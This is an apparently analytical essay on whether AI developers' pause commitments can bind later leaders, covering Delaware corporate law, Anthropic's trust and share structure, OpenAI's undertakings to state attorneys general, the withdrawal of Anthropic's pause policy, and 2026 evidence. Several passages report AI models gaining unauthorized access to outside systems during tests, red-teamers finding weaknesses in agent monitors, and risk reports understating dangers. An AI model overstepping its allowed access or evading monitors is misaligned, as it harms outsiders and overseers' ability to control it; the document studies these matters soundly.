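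Some founders have used a private agreement instead. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, an agreement gave its founder, Ken Moelis, what Mondaq describes as sweeping approval rights over most company decisions. A pension fund sued almost nine years later. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, ruled that the main provisions were void because they left the directors too little room to use their own judgment. The court accepted that the same provisions would have been valid in the charter (Cooley, 2026).

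Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise its shareholders that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with someone's consent, provided the company gets something in return. According to Baker Donelson, the terms must be lawful in a charter, and the amendment covers older agreements but not lawsuits already under way. The Moelis case therefore continued under the old law.

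On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. According to Governance Intelligence, the court reasoned that the agreement was at most voidable, meaning that it stood unless somebody challenged it in time, because the company could have lawfully reached the same result by other routes. The court used a three-year limit as its guide, and the fund had waited about three times as long. The judges did not need to decide whether the agreement was valid in the first place, and the fund's lawyers lost a $6 million fee (Jones Day, 2026).

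*Quickturn* still restricts a board acting alone, but a board can now bind its successors quite tightly by contracting with a willing shareholder. For example, a charitable trust that owned one share of an AI developer could obtain the company's promise not to train certain models without the trust's consent. The next board could not cancel the promise, although the trust could waive it. After a few years, it might also be too late for other shareholders to challenge the agreement as written.

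### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders' financial interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's offer for Twitter as an example. Gadinis says the price was so high that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

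Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

This duty helps a chief executive who wants to pause, because investors would find it hard to sue her for giving up profits. It does much less to restrain one who wants to carry on. The statute does not fix how much weight each interest gets, and courts will rarely overturn a balance struck by informed directors with no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot. Anthropic explains that this corporate form permits directors to weigh the public's interests without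 making them accountable to the public. One board could therefore pause a model and the next could release it on the same evidence, and both might be within the law.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's more distinctive arrangements determine who chooses the directors. A single Class T share gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the filing for its public share sale (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The share has no expiry date, so it would outlast any chief executive (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing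 denies them authority over daily management or strategy.

The rules for overriding the trust have changed several times. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an earlier charter, under which enough stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a "kill switch". According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the charter in force in early October 2026 had no such override, though loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement did. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

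The founders' power comes from a Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. It lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders might well be divided over an expensive pause, and if they were and the question came to a shareholder vote, investors would decide it.

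The founders also have money at stake, although each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share on November 18. Each founder has about 240 million shares, so the fifth each keeps would be worth about $4 billion. Employees who own shares would also gain from a higher price. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trust have the kind of financial interest that the trust was designed to exclude.

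The trust also has to use its powers. According to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was still empty in early October, after a director resigned in May. The trust's appointees were therefore only half of the six serving directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

None of these share classes binds the company to a particular response to a dangerous model. Anthropic's commitment to pause was in a company policy, which its leaders could and did change in February 2026.

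### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's strongest obligations are to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the foundation would own about a quarter of the business. The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for written commitments.

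One condition listed in Delaware News (2025) is that the foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors. Under the memorandum that OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed, this control lasts as long as the foundation holds special Class N stock. The memorandum also records a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, but makes it subject to the directors' fiduciary duties, so even a promise to a state can contain the kind of exit that the *Omnicare* majority wanted.

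Under another undertaking, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual balancing duty, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, considers it the most important undertaking. A safety committee of the foundation's board can also require safeguards or halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested two delays and met no resistance.

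OpenAI's leaders cannot rewrite these undertakings alone, but they can ask the attorneys general to modify them. Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI would ask if its structure made a share sale difficult. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may care less about the agreement. The foundation could weaken its control by giving up its Class N stock, though the states are entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the corporation's, so the two boards could hardly check each other. OpenAI had promised to add a second such director within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a public offering.

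California's Senate Bill 53 penalizes a developer that breaks its own published framework, but OpenAI has two frameworks. It published the newer one in May 2026 to comply with that law and with European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level. That promise remains in the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can revise. OpenAI did slow Astra's development as the older framework required, so a voluntary promise can have some effect. But a future leader who wanted to drop the promise to stop development would face a weaker legal obstacle than the statute might suggest.

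### Who can release a later board

| Where the pause clause is | Who can lift it |
|---|---|
| Board policy | The later board, by an ordinary vote |
| Board policy that forbids repeal | Probably the later board, because of *Quickturn* |
| Charter | The board and the shareholders, by whatever majority the charter requires |
| Agreement with a shareholder | The company and that shareholder |
| Contract with an outsider | The outsider, or the board if it breaks the contract and pays damages |
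| Undertaking to a state | The officials then in office |
| Statute | The legislature |

By default, Delaware law leaves the decision to the directors in office, because they have to answer for the company on the facts at the time. A board's own policy therefore binds its successors weakly, whether they want to change it because of new evidence or a share sale. Charters, contracts and statutes bind more strongly because someone other than the later board must agree to a release or can make a breach expensive. Drafters who use one of these have to consider what that other party will know and want, since investors with a vote on the charter may be even keener than the chief executive to end a pause.

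## The dispute over Anthropic's withdrawn pause commitment

Anthropic's promise to pause was only company policy, and the company withdrew it on February 24, 2026, before any model had required a pause. Both sides in the dispute that followed compared the old policy to the ropes that held Ulysses, but disagreed about whether it had ever bound the company that way.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed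 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

When announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need. So it had promised to pause for the most dangerous models without deciding what would end the pause.

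Anthropic also kept the power to amend the policy. The board could approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need its consent. The 2023 text allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. From October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

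The policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the need to meet ASL-3 led it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that block requests and answers about subjects such as biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

### What replaced it

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the American government had little interest in safety rules, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

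Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company adds that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

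The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do alone. It recommends that developers of dangerous models make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but Anthropic does not commit to following its industry recommendations by itself. Its own plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades its progress. Missing a goal would embarrass the company but would not stop its training. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this in October, ahead of a January 2027 target.

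Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the overall risk from its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve the report and decide whether development or deployment should continue.

The only remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass a threshold for automating AI research.

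| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
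| Strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, and it probably describes the usual situation. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. A large lead is also unlikely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

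Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the general promise to pause. According to its page of updates (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Zinner (2026) still cited that version in mid-November in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

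Two of them changed the definition of the threshold for automated research. Anthropic now counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice its former speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Zinner reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. For this case, the current policy sets out plans for stronger security, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, and outside review, but it does not require Anthropic to stop.

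### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He published a long defense of it the day it came out, speaking for himself, not the company. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim, and that he had wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test rules that governments might later impose, and to build agreement about the risks.

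Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its drafters anticipated the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't. His example is Anthropic's security work. The policy led staff to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thinks this may have taken effort away from many less glamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

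That is a good argument against fixing the details of safeguards years ahead. It is weaker against a promise to stop until the company can show that the risk is acceptable, because such a promise does not specify the method. Anthropic had already moved in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced several fixed tests and lists of controls with more general standards but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

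Karnofsky also writes that in 2023 he had imagined a model would at some point cross a recognizable line, and that Anthropic could then stop and persuade others to act. Instead there was a long "grey zone". Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping someone build a weapon was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with biology in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

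In the grey zone, a pause is unlikely to convince anyone else, but it could still be necessary. With the losses assumed in the earlier calculation, pausing is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20 percent. A developer could believe the chance is well above that and still be unable to prove to a skeptical government that the danger is high. A clause that requires proof of safety is meant for this situation.

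Karnofsky also thinks the threat of a pause was affecting the company's judgment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to slow down or stop, which would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he expected Risk Reports to be more honest once an unwelcome conclusion no longer had such severe consequences.

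Anthropic's own statements show how easily this pressure could have influenced its assessments. Two weeks before the change, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating research, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Karnofsky's account is valuable because few insiders describe such pressure openly. But instead of removing the consequence, Anthropic could have kept it and given the assessment to people who would lose nothing by a pause. The new policy moves slightly in this direction by providing for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, although they can only comment on Anthropic's decisions and cannot overrule them.

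Some targets also seemed out of reach. People at Anthropic generally understood the higher levels to require protection against hackers working for states. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either pursue long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometers, where people run faster by trying to beat their own best time than by trying to break the world record.

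This explains why the higher levels did little to motivate staff. But a conditional pause commitment requires a company to stop if it cannot reach the target, so the target's difficulty is a reason to drop the commitment only if stopping would be a mistake.

Karnofsky thinks pausing alone would probably be a mistake. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company that is winning is in a better position to propose a slowdown than one that has dropped out. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough to commit to a pause in advance.

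The case depends heavily on this last judgment. If a lone pause would make the world more dangerous, even a perfectly drafted clause should not require one. But the judgment is a forecast of how rivals, investors and politicians would react, and the company making it would bear most of the burden of a pause. One critic replied that developers are careful only if they act carefully, so a company that moves as fast as its reckless rivals is no longer careful. Another objected that Karnofsky treated political will as outside Anthropic's control, when Anthropic could help to create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

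Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this. So far events have neither confirmed nor refuted his prediction. OpenAI slowed Astra under its framework, but only for weeks, and Anthropic has since delayed one training run by at least six weeks, though no promise required it to.

### What people thought they had been promised

Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs a meeting place and an online forum for AI safety researchers. He reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound them to the mast. He had been asking them about what he took to be an earlier promise not to advance the abilities of AI models. Many of them disputed that Anthropic had broken that promise, and said that the policy, unlike any vague assurances he might have heard, was an explicit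 commitment he should hold the company to.

These are one man's recollections of private conversations, but Karnofsky does not dispute the general impression. He wrote that it had been easy to see the policy as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent. Another critic was less forgiving and pointed to Karnofsky's 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, which described companies promising to delay development if they needed more time for safeguards. Karnofsky answered that the essay had also discussed escape clauses, like the one METR proposed in 2023, and had presented the promises mainly as a route to regulation.

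Habryka's second argument is that a company has not committed itself to pausing under certain conditions if it can change those conditions whenever it likes. A defender of Anthropic replied that the text had stated plainly when the company would pause, and that whether the company might later amend the text was a separate question. Habryka thought this left out the condition that turned out to matter, which was whether the leaders still thought a pause was a good idea when the time came. He suggested that Anthropic should have called the policy an internal document, published for transparency, that made no promises about the future.

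Karnofsky objected to the claim that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He also thinks the old policy had force mostly because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly adopted a goal, so anyone who endangered the goal met resistance.

Both descriptions seem right. The policy did more than Habryka's argument implies, because it slowed the company's leaders down and got safeguards built. But the resistance came from their colleagues, who mostly shared the company's interests. Outsiders who were counting on the promise had no say in whether Anthropic withdrew it.

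One critic said the change broke a promise that many people had relied on, for instance when choosing their careers. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised that so few people had specified who had promised what, or who had changed their plans as a result.

Specific cases would make the complaint stronger, though people may be reluctant to discuss their careers in public. Anthropic's account of its influence gives the critics some indirect support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive writes that many of the company's hires joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He does not mention the pause commitment, but a company that attracts recruits through its safety practices should expect some of them to feel misled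 when it drops a prominent one.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. He worries that companies punished for every retreat will be afraid to admit mistakes or will promise very little to begin with. But outsiders can rarely see enough to judge the merits. In this case they did not have the test results, the security plans or the leaders' private forecasts about rivals. A presumption against loosening is a crude substitute for that information and will sometimes penalize a good change. Without that presumption, though, a company could withdraw any promise by giving an explanation that nobody else could check.

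Amodei's and Karnofsky's financial interests give outsiders another reason for caution. One critic was astonished that people had written at such length about the decision without mentioning that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares, and that Karnofsky would benefit through his wife, Daniela Amodei, one of the founders. Karnofsky's financial interest does not make his arguments wrong, and several of them do not depend on who makes them. It matters most for the claims that readers have to take on trust, such as his assessment of how rivals would respond to a pause.

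### The trigger, the enforcer and the key

The trigger for Anthropic's pause commitment was a finding about a model's abilities, unlike the trigger on Ulysses' ship, which was an island that anyone could see. The company made that finding itself, using tests that often gave no clear answer. When acting on such a trigger also requires a large sacrifice, the people applying it have both a motive and an opportunity to decide that it has not occurred. Karnofsky described this pressure.

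The old policy had no independent enforcer. The trust could advise, employees could complain and outsiders could criticize, but none of them could stop the board from changing the promise. Governments might have provided an enforcer. One commenter asked Karnofsky why existing rules had not done so, since the European Union's code of practice calls on developers to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and California requires them to follow their published frameworks. Anthropic says it handles such legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so it could rewrite its voluntary policy without changing that document.

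Amodei led Anthropic both when it made the promise and when it withdrew it, so a later self, not a successor, undid the commitment. That later self had learned relevant things, especially how poorly the tests worked, but it also had more to lose from a pause. Karnofsky argued for withdrawing the promise early because abandoning it just as it began to bind would have sent rivals a much worse signal. Acting early probably also allowed for a calmer decision, but the leaders already thought they might reach the higher thresholds within two years and had a fair idea of what they would lose by pausing.

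The new policy gives the trust somewhat more power. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. But the board still only has to consult the trust to change the policy itself, so it could remove the trust's veto without the trust's agreement.

Amodei considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he has also made a broader promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Whether this promise takes effect depends on Anthropic's own later opinion, whereas the trigger on Ulysses' ship did not depend on his.

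### How other developers treat careless rivals

Other developers had made their safeguards depend on their rivals before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole and wrote that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's rewritten policy similarly separates recommendations for the industry from the company's own plans.

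In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level unless a careless rival's release activates the escape clause. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or well protected. When neither company can tell what its rivals are doing, only OpenAI's promise applies.

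## What later AI leaders knew and what pressures they faced

In 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide several times whether to slow down, mostly at their own discretion. Their choices are the best evidence so far of how better-informed leaders behave when caution requires them to give something up. This evidence is more about leaders' later selves than their successors, because OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Amodei led their companies in both 2023 and 2026. A successor who had not made the promises might feel less bound by them.

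### What the drafters of 2023 lacked

When the companies wrote their first frameworks, a model breaking into strangers' computers was a hypothetical danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned a broader set of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

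The fourth incident took place in January 2026, a month before Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. The company had a record of the incident when it made that decision, but did not discover the incident for another six months. Later leaders have far more evidence than the drafters had, but they still have to find and read it.

Later AI leaders also have to interpret the evidence. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to the model's goals, according to a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). A separate case is harder to explain that way, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on while testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting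 incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the runs are better evidence of what the model will attempt than of what customers could get it to do.

Developers have also learned about the weaknesses of their own defenses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents and found new vulnerabilities in both.

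The most valuable inside information may be about the speed of research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

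Outsiders had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that the released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. Anthropic's leaders could see those scores months before anyone outside, so they knew something important that no one writing a clause in 2023 could have taken into account.

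Even insiders find the data hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and even a 12-fold speed-up may be compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's abilities depend on both research ideas and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, ideas have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding ideas takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, effective labor must rise by the square of that two- to threefold increase, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at roughly ten times, though this estimate is very uncertain.

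Finally, developers now write down why they think their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out eight claims in its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes. The drafters of 2023 had nothing like it. But the company wrote the report about its own models, so it resembles the file that the imaginary chief executive brought to the board, and its value depends on how well it holds up when outsiders examine it.

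### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

In 2026 METR published three reviews of sections of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports and, in March, a review of a separate report on sabotage. In each of the three Risk Report reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low but found that Anthropic had not made its case well enough.

In May, METR (2026) accepted the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic's report. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

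The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing from the review. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk as of July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

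A judgment that risk is low because models have limited ability becomes less reliable as models improve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. A chief executive who remembered only that reviewers had judged the risk low could therefore rely on that judgment after the main reason for it no longer held.

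In November, METR found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. The company's public report in August had put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The gap is tiny, but two was the figure in Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already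 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In this case, people inside Anthropic seem to have understood the evidence better than their public statement suggested. An enforcer who relied on that statement would have been misled even if the company's leaders were reasoning well. The same problem could arise whenever a board or regulator learns about a danger from the people it might have to overrule.

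In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allowed this, but the statement left open whether the existing models had crossed the threshold earlier.

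Karnofsky hoped that assessments would become more honest once an unwelcome finding no longer forced a pause. The August report appeared under the looser policy, but its public version was still too reassuring. The amended filing was franker. The looser policy may have helped, but it was not the only reason, since the filing came five days after METR published and companies can be liable for misleading investors in such documents.

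All three reviews of the Risk Reports found errors that made the reports too reassuring. Drafters who want to estimate how much a later leader's judgment is distorted should look for this pattern. The reviews are weak evidence of the size of the distortion, because reviewers of an argument for safety are more likely to notice overstated claims than understated ones, and because all three reviews concerned one company.

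Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially to serve as a check, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. For the acceleration study, METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. These pressures would tend to soften METR's findings, so its criticisms of Anthropic deserve more weight than its agreement.

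### Money, rivals and people who left

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq in November 2026. This gave its leaders an obvious reason to avoid bad news, although the rules for public companies also gave them a reason to disclose the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is a co-founder, so both people who approve each Risk Report have a great deal of money in the company. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Competition can therefore lead a company to withhold evidence from outsiders even when nobody is trying to hide a danger.

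Calvin also complained about deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for the industry to slow down. Even if he is right, commitments that large resemble the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, because they make a long pause much more expensive for whoever has to decide on one.

Pressure from rivals is harder to separate from honest belief. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry more effectively if it is the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who believes this can make a safety argument for almost any step that keeps the company ahead. The belief could be correct, but acting on it also gives investors what they want, and a board would struggle to tell whether he was motivated by the belief or by investors. Mowshowitz (2026),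 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place or from a shared lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, so they disagree partly about how much influence a slower company would lose.

Anthropic's leaders have also accepted some losses. In reply to Calvin, Amodei cited the company's strict filters on biological questions, its delayed release of Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices were expensive, but thinks the company had to make several of them for other reasons.

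Some people inside the companies thought their employers were giving in to the pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Digital Market Reports reported in October that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

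The resignations show that people with inside knowledge can reach a different conclusion from their leaders. They are useful evidence because people who resign usually give up pay and influence, so speaking out was not in their interest. But colleagues who agreed with the leaders stayed and had less reason to speak publicly, so the resignations cannot show what most informed employees believed.

### Delays that leaders chose

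Despite these pressures, both companies slowed down in 2026. They did not all delay the same thing.

| Company and month | What it delayed | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a similar model with safeguards | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, August | One kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first | Models at or near the Critical level in cybersecurity |
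| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next-generation model | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company ended the pause after removing live internet access from its frontier training, and it can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

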